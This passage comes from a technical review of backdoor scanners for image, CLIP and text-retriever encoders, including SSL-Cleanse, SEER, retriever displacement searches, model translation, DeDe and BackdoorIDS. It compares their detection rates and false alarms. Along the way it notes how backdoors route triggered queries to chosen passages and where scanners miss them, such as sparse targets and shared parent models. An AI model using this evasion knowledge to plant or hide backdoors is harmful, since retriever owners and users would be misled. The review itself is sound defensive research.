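| 6 | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| 7 | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 0% |

As agreement among the outputs fell, so did the attacker's control over the result. But at a weight of 6, triggered texts still got a wrong answer 78% of the time, while LMSanitator found only half the backdoors. An attacker who only wants wrong answers therefore loses less by spreading the outputs than one who wants a particular answer.

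### Retriever backdoors with and without a common destination

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested their scanners on retrievers, so we can only infer how well they would work there. A backdoor that sends every triggered query to one vector is the closest match to the backdoors these scanners look for. LMSanitator's search should carry over to a retriever built on a model like BERT, but its thresholds might not, partly because many text encoders give unrelated texts high similarities even without a trigger.

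If the backdoor makes every triggered query return one existing document, the queries' embeddings should also be similar to one another, but perhaps not at 0.99. If their mean similarity to the document is 0.9, their average similarity to one another is at least 0.81. That may be enough to rank the document first, but a search with DECREE's condition would still need a larger trigger than the attacker's. A looser condition might work better if clean retrievers rarely meet it. Xu and colleagues found that backdoors that always retrieve the same document were harder to hide from detectors than backdoors without a common target, which gives some indirect support for expecting a detectable pattern.

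Agreement should be weaker when the attacker wants to promote any document with a certain mark. In Long and colleagues' experiments with grammar errors, for example, most triggered queries stayed near their original subject. Suppose two queries have a similarity of 0.24, and the trigger adds the same vector to both, equal in length to the queries and at right angles to them. Their similarity rises to 0.62. A change that large could easily bring up marked documents, but DECREE would not count it as agreement.

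An agreement search would probably also miss a backdoor that sends each triggered query to a different unhelpful passage. Even a defender who had the exact trigger could see no more agreement among queries after adding it than before.

The search should also fail for backdoors that work only for one topic or for chosen inputs, because they affect few of the inputs in a mixed batch. Testing one topic or person at a time would not help much, since inputs that share a topic or person already have similar embeddings in a clean encoder.

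## Clusters and reference examples as substitute labels

A defender can also build a list of candidate targets from data and test each one, as Neural Cleanse tests each class of a classifier. One way is to cluster the embeddings of unlabelled inputs and use the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. Another is to take one example of each class the attacker might have chosen and use its embedding as the target. Both methods give the search a specific target, whereas DECREE only requires triggered inputs to have similar embeddings.

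*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) uses clustering to find poisoned images in training data, because images with the trigger tend to form their own cluster. The user has to set the number of clusters. In *DEFUSE* (2026), Chen, Gui and colleagues describe recent defenses that build pseudo-labels by clustering and then reuse detectors made for classifiers. They object that defenders can rarely get such pseudo-labels in advance.

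### How SSL-Cleanse scans clusters

SSL-Cleanse, the scanner by Zheng and colleagues, computes its pseudo-labels during the scan. The defender needs the encoder and a small set of unlabelled images. The scanner embeds the images and sorts the embeddings into K clusters with K-means. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

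It then searches for a trigger for each cluster. At every step the search draws one image c from the candidate cluster and one image x from any other cluster, adds the current trigger to x to get x′, and lowers

−cos( f(c), f(x′) ) + λ · |m|

where f is the encoder and m the mask, as in Neural Cleanse. The first term replaces the classification loss. It rewards a trigger that makes an image from elsewhere look to the encoder like a member of the candidate cluster.

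The scanner runs a second search for each cluster with a different penalty, |m · Δ|, which multiplies the mask by the pattern Δ and so measures the trigger's magnitude instead of its area. Zheng and colleagues added this search for image-wide triggers such as CTRL's. *Checkerboard* (2026) gives independent evidence that area is the wrong measure for such triggers. Its attack on classifiers also changes every pixel slightly, and Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models anomaly indices of only 0.96 and 1.12.

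With K clusters, the scanner gets K trigger sizes and K magnitudes. It computes the anomaly index within each list and reports a backdoor if any cluster has an unusually small value with an index above 2.

### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many classes an unlabelled set contains. SSL-Cleanse tries a range of values for K and scores each result with the silhouette coefficient. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is

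s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A point halfway between two clusters scores 0, and a negative score means the point is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score for K is the average over all points.

The Kneedle algorithm plots these scores against K, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and draws a straight line between the ends of the curve. It chooses the K whose score lies farthest from the line. On ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes, this gave K = 20, so each cluster would contain five classes on average. Zheng and colleagues suspect that noisy samples distort the curve.

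Their remedy is a sliding window, which replaces each score with the average of itself and its neighbours. If three successive values of K score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.33, the middle one looks like a possible knee, but the window lowers its score to 0.36. With the window, the method chose K = 100 and reached 80% detection accuracy on ImageNet-100, which Zheng and colleagues call a 30% improvement. If they mean percentage points, accuracy without the window was 50%, no better than guessing.

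The defender still has to choose the window's width and the list of values to try. Zheng and colleagues could check their cluster count because ImageNet-100 has a known number of classes. A collection of Wikipedia passages has no such number, so a defender who got 20 clusters from it could not tell if that was too few.

### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored image encoders. They used the SSL-Backdoor and CTRL attacks and three methods of training encoders without labels. The table shows the totals across the three methods.

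| Training images and attack | Backdoored encoders found, of 150 | Clean encoders flagged, of 150 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 99 | 14 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 112 | 14 | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 108 | 22 | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 131 | 24 | 85.7% |

SSL-Cleanse's accuracy averaged 82.2% on ImageNet-100 and 81.3% overall, well above DECREE's roughly 50% on these attacks. However, it missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders and flagged 12% of the clean ones. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem on a public platform, where most models are clean. If 100 of 10,000 encoders had a backdoor, the scanner would find about 75 of them and raise about 1,220 false alarms.

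Sample size also affects accuracy. Against CTRL, on encoders trained with one of the three methods, increasing the sample from 5% to 10% of the training set raised accuracy from 71% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 85% on ImageNet-100. A scan with 10% of ImageNet-100 took about 20 minutes.

These figures are probably optimistic for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues allow the defender's images to come from outside the training set, but they measured their samples as a share of the training set, so the attacker's target was one of the classes in the sample. Their accuracy figures also measure only whether the verdict on the encoder was right, so a scan that flagged the wrong cluster in a backdoored encoder would still count as a success.

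### When two clusters merge

A wrong cluster count can hide a target even if the search works perfectly. Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, as in the toy retriever. The documents form six tight groups at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, and a trigger of size 20 sends every query to 0°. For each cluster, the scanner looks for the smallest trigger that brings queries within 20° of the cluster's centre. The trigger sizes below are invented, and the anomaly indices are calculated from them.

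| Clustering | Trigger sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clusters | 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 97.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Five, with 0° and 60° merged | 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 100 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Seven, with 0° split in two | 20, 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 | 95 | 10 | 5.1 |

With six clusters, the scanner flags the target easily. When the groups at 0° and 60° merge, the new cluster's centre is at 30°. The attacker's trigger leaves queries 30° away from that centre, so it doesn't meet the condition. The search has to find a larger trigger, and the merged cluster then doesn't stand out from the others.

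The result depends on the scanner's condition for success. If the trigger only had to move images closer to the merged cluster's centre than to any other, the attacker's trigger would succeed, because 0° is closer to 30° than to any other centre. The merged cluster would get a size of 20 and the scanner would flag it, though the defender still wouldn't know which of the two groups the attacker chose. SSL-Cleanse's loss is more like the 20° condition, because it rewards closeness to the cluster's images and ignores the other clusters.

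Too many clusters do less harm here than too few. Splitting the target group gives two small triggers instead of one, but the index is still 5.1. A defender who is unsure of the count could therefore choose a higher one and accept a longer scan. However, splitting the target group into very many pieces would eventually shift the median, as many infected labels do in Neural Cleanse.

### One reference example per class

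If the defender already has a list of classes, one example of each can replace the clusters. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tried this on image encoders in *UNICORN*, as an extension of a trigger search for classifiers. Their main aim was to recover triggers such as photo filters and warping, which are not small patches. Alongside the mask and pattern, they train one neural network to convert the image into another representation, where the search adds the trigger, and a second to convert it back. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with filter, warping or colour-reduction triggers, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked 95% to almost 100% of the time, compared with 56% to 74% for Neural Cleanse's.

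For encoders, they replaced the classification loss with similarity to a reference image. The search looks for a trigger t that maximises the average of

cos( f(x ⊕ t), f(r) )

over clean images x, where r is a single image of the candidate class. They used encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with backdoors from the BadEncoder attack. To measure success, they trained a classifier for STL-10 on each encoder and counted how many images with the trigger it put in the target class.

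| Target class | Success rate of the attacker's trigger | Success rate of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |
| Average | 97.87% | 97.01% |

The recovered trigger was also a patch in the same corner as the attacker's. This shows that one example is enough to direct the search, at least for a strong backdoor.

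It is weaker evidence that a defender could detect such a backdoor. BadEncoder assumes that the attacker has a few images of the target class, and Wang, Mei and colleagues gave their search an image from that class. They report success rates for these three true targets, but not for classes that nobody attacked or for clean encoders. A defender would need both, because some classes are easy to reach without a backdoor. The defender must also know which classes to try and have a suitable image of each. Measuring a success rate also requires a classifier, which requires labelled data for some task.

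### Searching for the target and the trigger together

In CLIP-like models, the attacker can choose any piece of text as the target. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) avoids testing every possible target by making the target part of the search. It estimates that Neural Cleanse, which takes over 10 hours for 1,000 image classes, would need about 20 days for the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary.

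SEER embeds every entry in that vocabulary and takes the average, F₀, as its first guess at the target. It then adjusts the trigger and the guess F together to lower

(1 − S) + λ₁ · |m| + λ₂ · ‖F − F₀‖

where S is the average cosine similarity between the images with the trigger and F. The second term keeps the trigger small. The third keeps F from wandering too far from the embeddings of real words, since otherwise F could simply follow the images wherever the trigger sent them.

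After each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In a backdoored model with the target "airplanes", that word rose from 34,662nd place to first after one step, while the top words in a clean model kept changing. SEER reports a backdoor when −log(1 − S) is above 3, which means a similarity S above about 0.95.

| Attack | Backdoored models found, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 10 | Target text identified, of 10 |
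|---|---|---|---|
| White square in a fixed place | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| White square, second task | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Picture blended into the whole image | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Patch in varying places | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| BadEncoder | 8 | 0 | 7 |

SEER found 46 of the 50 backdoors with no false alarms, and a scan of one CLIP model took under ten minutes. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing that it separated their clean models from their backdoored ones, so SEER could do worse on unfamiliar models. The clean models averaged between 1.65 and 2.63, depending on the architecture, and the BadEncoder models averaged only 3.25.

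The target didn't have to be a single word from the vocabulary. SEER returned "table" for "on a table" and "stop" for "stop sign". It also detected a model with eight triggers and eight targets, though it named only one of the targets. Unlike Neural Cleanse, SEER doesn't compare targets with one another, so it has no baseline for the extra backdoors to distort.

Text triggers need a different search. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scans the text encoders of CLIP-like models without a list of targets. It reports that a trigger in these encoders makes the internal vectors of all the tokens in a text resemble one another, with an average similarity of about 0.8. The cause seems to be attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. The other tokens take in information mostly from the trigger, which overwhelms their own meaning. The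 scanner, AMDET, inserts one adjustable vector near the start of ordinary texts and optimises it to produce this resemblance, which recovers an approximate target embedding.

AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 clean and backdoored models, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of backdoors found. It also found features in OpenAI's original CLIP model that behave like a backdoor although nobody planted them. AMDET filters these out by examining how the loss changes around them. A cluster scan could run into the same features, and a cluster that is naturally easy to reach would look like a target.

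### Which uses of the label return

The substitutes restore Neural Cleanse's five uses of the label to different degrees.

| Use of the label | SSL-Cleanse | UNICORN on encoders | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the search | Images from one cluster | One reference image | A target embedding that changes during the search |
| Listing the possible attacks | Clusters found in the sample | Classes for which the defender has an example | No list |
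| Comparison group | The other clusters | The other classes, untested | None, fixed threshold |
| Defining success | Similarity to the cluster's images | A classifier's answers | Similarity of about 0.95 to the target |
| Identifying the target | The number of a cluster | The class of the reference image | The closest words |

Clustering a sample of embeddings restores the direction, the list of possible targets and the comparison group without labels. The list can miss targets, though, because an encoder can map inputs to regions where the sample has no cluster.

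Using a cluster as the target still leaves success without a clear definition, because similarity to a cluster is a matter of degree and its highest possible value depends on how spread out the cluster is. Suppose the images in one cluster have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, counting each image's similarity to itself. By the same reasoning as for DECREE's formula, their average vector has a length of about 0.71, which is also the highest average similarity a triggered image can have to the members. In a tighter cluster with an average of 0.81, the maximum is 0.9. A single threshold for both clusters would be harder to reach for the looser one, for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

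A cluster does not show which target the attacker chose, so someone has to look at its images and work out what they have in common. The defender still lacks the correct label of each input, which matters for repair.

### Clusters of passages in a retriever

None of these experiments used a text retriever, so the following is inference. A retriever's owner could cluster a sample of passages and, for each cluster, search for a trigger that moves queries toward it. The search would have to insert adjustable vectors into the query, as LMSanitator does, instead of changing pixels. With 100 clusters, the scan would need about as many searches as on ImageNet-100, while testing every Wikipedia passage would take 21 million.

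But the clusters depend on the sample, so a list made from one collection could miss targets in another. Even if the target passage is in the same collection, the sample is unlikely to include it. If the defender embedded 12,700 Wikipedia passages, about as many as the images in the largest SSL-Cleanse scans, the sample would have roughly a 1 in 1,650 chance of including the passage on Pavia Cathedral. Without that passage, the scan would rely on a nearby cluster, perhaps one about churches or Italian cities.

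Such a cluster may not be enough, because the search aims at its centre. In the earlier example, the cluster's members have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. A trigger that sends every query exactly onto a typical passage in that cluster gives the queries an average similarity of 0.5 to its members, while one that sends them toward the centre gives 0.71. The search would therefore select a trigger for the centre over one for the attacker's actual target, even if no passage is at the centre. Clusters suit the class-wide targets in Zheng and colleagues' experiments better than they suit a single target passage.

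Smaller clusters would have centres closer to individual passages. But dividing the full Wikipedia collection into a hundred clusters would put 210,000 passages in each, and making the clusters much smaller would bring the number of searches back towards one per passage. A defender could start with large clusters and subdivide only the suspicious ones, as long as the first round gives some sign of the target.

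Passages in sparse areas are a worse problem. K-means assigns even a remote passage to some cluster, and density-based methods may leave it out altogether. An attacker has a reason to prefer such a passage, because few neighbours could outrank it. The passages that are easiest to promote could therefore be the ones that clusters represent worst.

A target mark shared by many documents may not correspond to any cluster. Long and colleagues put grammar errors in randomly chosen passages, so the marked passages covered all kinds of subjects. A random sample of 12,700 passages would contain about six marked ones, too few to form one of 100 clusters. If the defender had a sample with many more marked passages, the backdoored encoder might group them together, as image encoders tend to do with poisoned images. Otherwise, a search over subject clusters would find little, since most triggered queries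 stayed close to their original subject.

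## Displacement from a reference as a substitute

A trigger can only change an encoder's output by moving the input's embedding. A scanner can therefore look for triggers that move inputs too far, without naming a target and without requiring the inputs to end up together. The displacement of an input x under a trigger t is

D(x, t) = 1 − cos( f(x), f(x ⊕ t) )

where f is the encoder. It is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction, 1 if it turns by a right angle and 2 if it reverses.

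Ordinary words also move embeddings, as they should. For example, adding "children" to a query about asthma treatment changes what the user is looking for. Displacement is evidence of a backdoor only when it exceeds some standard of normal movement, which the defender has to establish. Wei and colleagues compared their triggers with 200 ordinary words in the same model. Other defenses take the standard from a second model or build it from the suspect encoder itself.

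### A search for displacement in a retriever

Xu and colleagues use a second model in their adaptation of Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO to retrievers. The search learns a single vector u and places it in front of a question's word vectors, as if it were an extra word. Let D be the displacement that u causes in the suspect retriever, and D₀ the displacement it causes in a clean reference model, which here is the retriever the attacker started from. The search adjusts u to lower

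loss = −average of ( D(x, u) − 0.5 · D₀(x, u) ) + 0.01 · Ω(u)

over 128 sampled questions. The term Ω(u) penalises a u that is longer or shorter than the average word vector in the suspect model. The search also rescales u to that average length after each of its 120 steps, so u cannot cause a large displacement simply by being very long.

Subtracting D₀ steers the search away from vectors that would disrupt any retriever. Suppose the attacker's trigger has an average displacement of 0.50 in the suspect retriever and 0.05 in the reference, while some disruptive vector has 0.60 in both. The search would choose the disruptive vector if it used displacement alone, but the subtraction gives the trigger a score of 0.475 and the disruptive vector only 0.30. The weight of 0.5 cancels only half of the shared displacement, so the search would still prefer a vector with a displacement of 1 in both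 models, which would score 0.50.

Each displacement compares two embeddings from the same model, so the two models don't need matching embedding spaces. If training had rotated every embedding in the suspect retriever by 90°, D would not change.

After the search, the detector compares u with the vector of each word in a question and takes the highest cosine similarity as the question's score. A question that contains "author" scores high if u has ended up near the vector for "author". The search uses displacement, but the score depends on the question's words. A backdoor that responds to grammar errors, like the one Long and colleagues trained, has no trigger word for u to match.

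The Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO versions share this objective and scoring. Xu and colleagues ran them separately, so their results amount to two sets of runs of one method.

### What remains of Neural Cleanse

The search has no target and compares each question only with itself, so a vector that scatters questions in many directions can score as well as one that sends them all to the same document. One search covers the whole retriever, so there are no trigger sizes to compare and the outlier test can't be used. The reference model serves as the baseline for normal behavior instead.

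Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest trigger that achieves a fixed effect, while the retriever version looks for the largest effect that a trigger of fixed size (one vector of average length) can achieve.

Displacement from a reference can partly serve identification, one of the five uses of the target label. The vocabulary words closest to u suggest what the trigger is, but not what the backdoor retrieves. The owner could find that out by adding the suggested word to ordinary queries and checking whether one document keeps coming up.

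### Results on backdoored retrievers

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a test set whose questions each require several documents to answer. Thirty happened to contain the trigger, "author". In each of 200 runs, the search used 128 randomly chosen questions and the detector scored the other 872.

They measured success with the AUROC, the percent chance that a question with the trigger scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50. The table shows the average distance from 50, in either direction, for retrievers whose backdoors the attacker had not tried to hide.

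| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse version | PICCOLO version |
|---|---|---|
| No common target | 38.23 | 39.99 |
| One existing document | 24.98 | 26.72 |

The backdoor without a common target was easier to detect, although an agreement search like DECREE's would probably miss it. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their training method suggests a reason. They trained this backdoor to pull each triggered question toward a passage that the original retriever had scored among the lowest for that question, which is close to training for displacement itself. The other backdoor pulls every triggered question toward the Pavia Cathedral passage, which is nearer to some questions than to others.

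Suppose queries are spread evenly around a circle. If a trigger sends them all to one point, some barely move and others move to the opposite side, so the average displacement is 1. If the trigger sends each query to the point opposite its own, every displacement is 2. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the actual gap should be smaller. The backdoor can also move the target document's embedding toward the queries, so the queries move less.

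The 200 runs repeat the search but do not retrain the retriever, so part of the gap could come from the particular models. Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can make both kinds of backdoor harder for these scanners to detect while the attack keeps working.

### How much the separation is worth

A distance of 38.23 from 50 corresponds to an AUROC of about 88 if every run is above 50. Each run scored about 26 questions with the trigger and 846 without it. At an AUROC of 88, a defender reading the questions from most to least suspicious would have to read about 100 clean ones before reaching the average triggered one.

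In some runs, the triggered questions ranked lower than the others. For the backdoor with one target document, the average AUROC was 64.29 for the Neural Cleanse version and 67.74 for the PICCOLO version. These averages are only 14 and 18 points above chance, although the average distances from chance are 25 and 27 points. The distance counts deviations in either direction, so it gives full credit to runs that ranked the triggered questions lower. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would treat high scores as suspicious and would be misled in those runs.

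The results also vary a lot from run to run. On a second set of 1,000 questions, from TriviaQA, the Neural Cleanse version averaged an AUROC of 90.15 against the backdoor without a common target, with a standard deviation of 19.58. Only eight of those questions contained the trigger, so a change in the rank of one or two of them could shift the result noticeably.

All these figures measure how well the detector separates questions, not whether it can separate clean retrievers from backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues state this limit and report no results for a clean retriever. Such a baseline would be useful because the search always returns some vector u, even from a clean model. The 30 questions with the trigger share a word and often a form, such as "Who is the author of …?", so they could rank high or low together without any backdoor. A clean retriever might therefore score above or below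 50, which makes it hard to say how many of the 25 points for the one-document backdoor are due to the backdoor.

### Comparing two models by translation

A defender can also give the same input to two models and check whether they agree. For classifiers, this means comparing two labels. Two encoders have separate embedding spaces, sometimes of different dimensions, so their outputs are not directly comparable.

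Unnervik and colleagues solve this for face recognition with a translator, a single linear layer that turns one model's embedding e into W·e + c in the other model's space. They train the matrix W and the vector c on unlabelled face photographs, so that the translated embedding has a high cosine similarity to the other model's embedding of the same photograph. About 13,000 photographs were enough, and training took seconds on one consumer graphics card. Earlier studies found that models trained separately for similar tasks often differ by roughly a linear transformation, which is why such a simple translator can work.

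During deployment, both models embed every new photograph, and a low similarity between the two embeddings after translation raises an alarm. A clean model embeds the photograph of Bruce Lee with the checkerboard pattern as Bruce Lee, while the backdoored one embeds it as Rowan Atkinson. The defender needs only the embeddings, not the weights or any knowledge of the trigger.

Unnervik and colleagues paired several versions of the FaceNet model with one another and with InsightFace, an off-the-shelf model with a different architecture and different training photographs. They set the alarm threshold so that either 1% or 5% of ordinary photographs would raise a false alarm. The table shows the share of the impostor's triggered photographs that raised no alarm.

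| Model that keeps its own space | Translated model | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.56% | 0.00% | 11.10% | 4.22% |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.54% | 0.00% | 13.21% | 4.43% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.63% | 1.93% | 33.16% | 4.88% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.30% | 12.78% | 32.38% | 6.55% |
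| Backdoored FaceNet | Another backdoored FaceNet | 31.17% | 1.99% | 12.24% | 3.61% |

The method worked better when the two models were more similar to begin with. Two FaceNets trained on the same photographs rarely disagree, so a backdoor in one of them is easier to detect. FaceNet and InsightFace disagree more on ordinary faces, and the method missed a third to a half of the triggered photographs at the 1% threshold as a result. At a threshold of 0.1%, it often missed more than half, and it missed 91% in the worst pairing.

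The 5% threshold catches most triggered photographs, but it also raises false alarms when neither model in the pair has a backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues tested such pairs on photographs with the trigger patterns, and between 13% and 31% of the photographs raised an alarm. The patterns cover part of the face, and the two models react to that differently. At the 1% threshold, no more than 4.17% of the photographs raised an alarm.

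The last row of the table shows that the method can work even if both models have a backdoor, as long as the backdoors differ. The trigger for one model has no effect on the other, so the models still disagree. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to plant the same trigger and the same pair of people in both models, which is difficult if the models come from unrelated suppliers. However, two checkpoints on a public platform may descend from the same parent, and then they could share a backdoor and agree on the wrong face. The defender therefore has to weigh the sharper comparison that closely related models give against the risk that they share a backdoor.

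An alarm doesn't show which of the two models is at fault unless the defender already trusts one of them. Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding more models to identify the faulty one. They also expect the method to work best against the most effective backdoors, because a backdoor that imitates the victim more closely creates a larger disagreement between the models.

They tested only face recognition, but a retriever's owner could translate query embeddings in the same way, and one of the earlier studies they cite found linear maps between text models too. The comparison should catch both a backdoor that sends every query to one document and one that scatters queries, since the two retrievers would disagree in either case. It would be less useful against DisarmRAG, which probably changes the planted document's embedding more than the queries', unless the owner also compared document embeddings.

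### References built from the suspect encoder

A defender with no second model can study how the suspect encoder normally behaves and look for inputs that break the pattern. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder, a network that rebuilds an image from its embedding. The decoder learns which kinds of image usually go with which regions of the embedding space. If a backdoor moves a cat image's embedding into the airplane region, the decoder will rebuild something like an airplane, or nonsense, instead of the cat.

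An embedding loses most of an image's colours and background, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original. Let h be the decoder and v(x) the visible patches of the image x. The score is the reconstruction error

error(x) = ‖x − h( f(x), v(x) )‖²

The procedure usually hides 90% of each image in training. It hides 99% in testing, which makes the decoder depend more on the embedding. It raises an alarm when the error is more than 1.5 times the average training error. The decoder needs unlabelled images, which can come from a public dataset, and Hou and colleagues allow for up to 1% of them to contain the trigger. Training on 50,000 images took about 71 minutes.

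The decoder replaces the reference model, but it learns from the suspect encoder. This works as long as most embeddings reflect what their images show, because a few triggered images are not enough to make the decoder associate cats with the airplane region of the embedding space.

In a test on 10,000 images, 1% of them with the trigger, *DeDe* found 92% of the triggered images from the BadEncoder attack and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. That is about 92 correct alarms and 820 false ones. In a second test, half of the images had the trigger, and the share of triggered images it missed equalled the share of clean images it flagged in nearly every case. This suggests that Hou and colleagues chose the threshold to make the two error rates equal, which a defender could not do without knowing which images had the trigger.

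*BackdoorIDS* measures how far an image's embedding moves as the image is masked, and compares this with a standard taken from the same image. It divides the image into 256 squares and hides them one by one in random order, stopping after three quarters of them because the embeddings of clean images also change abruptly beyond that point. It uses the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings as the normal movement for the image. It multiplies this distance by a fixed factor to get a radius, then groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points within that radius of one another. It classifies the image as clean if the embeddings form one cluster and as triggered if they form more than one.

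For example, suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.002 apart on average, because the trigger is still visible and determines the embedding. Multiplying this by 5 gives a radius of 0.01. When the mask covers enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps by 0.3, so the sequence splits in two. In a clean image, the first embeddings might be 0.02 apart, which gives a radius of 0.1. Later steps of 0.03 stay within that radius.

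The next table compares the two methods. *DeDe* trained its decoder on STL-10 in every case, not on the encoder's own training set. Of the attacks, DRUPE hides triggered embeddings among clean ones, BadCLIP targets CLIP models with an optimised trigger, and BadVision backdoors a chatbot's vision encoder with an image-wide trigger. Each cell gives the share of triggered images found, then the share of clean images flagged.

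| Attack | *DeDe*, in its own test | *DeDe*, in the *BackdoorIDS* test | *BackdoorIDS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 97.2%, 2.8% | 89.0%, 18.5% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| DRUPE | 92.1%, 7.9% | 69.9%, 20.9% | 82.8%, 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, transformer encoder | 72.1%, 27.9% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 95.8%, 25.8% |
| BadVision | not tested | 7.0%, 29.7% | 97.0%, 23.8% |

*DeDe* did worse in the second test on every attack, and against BadVision it flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. The BadVision test used detailed photographs, which are harder for the decoder to rebuild. The drop suggests that which images count as normal depends on the decoder's training data. It is not a clean measure of how well *DeDe* carries over to new settings, because the two tests used different encoders and images, and *BackdoorIDS* presents a rival method.

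*BackdoorIDS* found more of the triggered images but raised many false alarms. In the DRUPE test it flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones, so about one in five flagged images had a trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 56%, because a flagged image counted as an error. About half of the 109 triggered images it missed did not activate the backdoor. Strong image compression was a bigger problem, because for a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the method stopped recognising triggered images once the JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

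The method needs no extra data to check an image, but someone still has to choose the factor. *BackdoorIDS* uses 5 for small networks trained from scratch and 50 for CLIP and similar large models, whose embeddings change less in the first steps. These values come from experience with such models, so the method still depends on some outside knowledge of how embeddings normally move.

Both methods judge one image at a time, so the owner of a downloaded encoder learns nothing about a backdoor from them until a triggered image arrives. A trigger search can start before anyone uses the model. Both methods would also have difficulty with short text queries. A ten-word question allows only ten steps of masking, and hiding the word that names its subject could move a clean embedding as far as hiding a trigger does. A text version of the decoder would have to reconstruct the query from its embedding,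 and would need an error measure that accepts paraphrases.

### Where a trusted reference comes from

In Xu and colleagues' test, the reference is the exact model the attacker modified, so almost every difference between the two retrievers comes from the backdoor. A real defender could come close to this if the vendor fine-tuned a public model, named it correctly and started from a clean copy. If the parent is not clean, the search's weight of 0.5 helps. A trigger with a displacement of 1 in both models would still score 0.5, more than most ordinary words could. With a weight of 1, it would score 0 and the search would miss it.

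A vendor who trained the retriever from scratch has no parent model to offer as a reference. Another company's retriever isn't a suitable substitute, even though the displacement formula doesn't require similar embedding spaces. The search places the same vector u in front of the question in both models, and u only has a comparable meaning if the two models represent words in nearly the same way, which unrelated models don't. A defender could limit the search to real words, which both models can process, but would then lose the smooth search that adjustable vectors make possible.

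Translation works between unrelated models, but the InsightFace results show that normal disagreement between models can hide much of the backdoor. Training a clean retriever for comparison would take the data and computing power that the defender hoped to save by downloading one. The decoder and the masking method need no second model, but neither has been shown to work on text retrievers.

Legitimate fine-tuning is meant to change which documents a query retrieves, so it makes even a good reference less reliable. Xu and colleagues trained one of their retrievers, Contriever, normally on search data for an epoch before they planted any backdoor. A defender who compared the finished model with the public Contriever would measure the combined effects of both stages.

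Rotating the whole space does not change the displacement, but fine-tuning can make some words move queries further. For example, if a company fine-tunes a retriever on patents, where the word "claim" has a special meaning, adding "claim" to a query might cause a displacement of 0.30, compared with 0.05 in the parent, and a score of 0.275. If the model also has a trigger that scores 0.475, the search will still find the trigger. If the model has no backdoor, the search may return "claim", and the defender has to decide whether 0.275 is too high for a model without one. To decide, they would need to know how far words move queries in other retrievers fine-tuned on patents without a backdoor.

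## Judging anomalies and repairing the model without labels

Neural Cleanse also uses a classifier's labels to judge whether a trigger is suspiciously small and to repair the model. A search for agreement or displacement returns one number for a whole encoder, so the defender has to compare it with results from other encoders they trust to be clean.

### How many clean encoders a threshold needs

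The developers of DECREE, LMSanitator and SEER set or checked their cut-offs on models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender who does the same needs quite a few clean encoders. Suppose they scan n of them and flag a new encoder only if its result is more extreme than all n. If the new encoder is also clean and resembles the others, any of the n + 1 encoders is equally likely to have the most extreme result, so the chance of a false alarm is

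1 / (n + 1)

This is about 9% with ten clean encoders, and reaching 1% takes 99. Few defenders could train that many. Public encoders are easier to collect, but some may have backdoors of their own. They also vary in size, training data and temperature, all of which can affect scan results.

Detectors that score individual queries can compare each query with the others, but they still need a threshold. Xu and colleagues set one at the 95th percentile of the scores for questions without the trigger, using the same questions they tested. A real defender doesn't know which questions lack the trigger, but could flag the highest 5% of all scores. If 30 of 1,000 questions contain the trigger, this flags 50 questions, and at least 20 of them are clean however well the detector ranks them.

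### Baseline similarity in text encoders

Clean text encoders differ widely in how similar they make unrelated texts. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six popular encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or more. The table shows how many pairs reached a cosine of 0.8 in each encoder, and how many of those pairs people had also rated at 0.8 or more. The last column gives the second figure after a correction Tacheny calls calibration.

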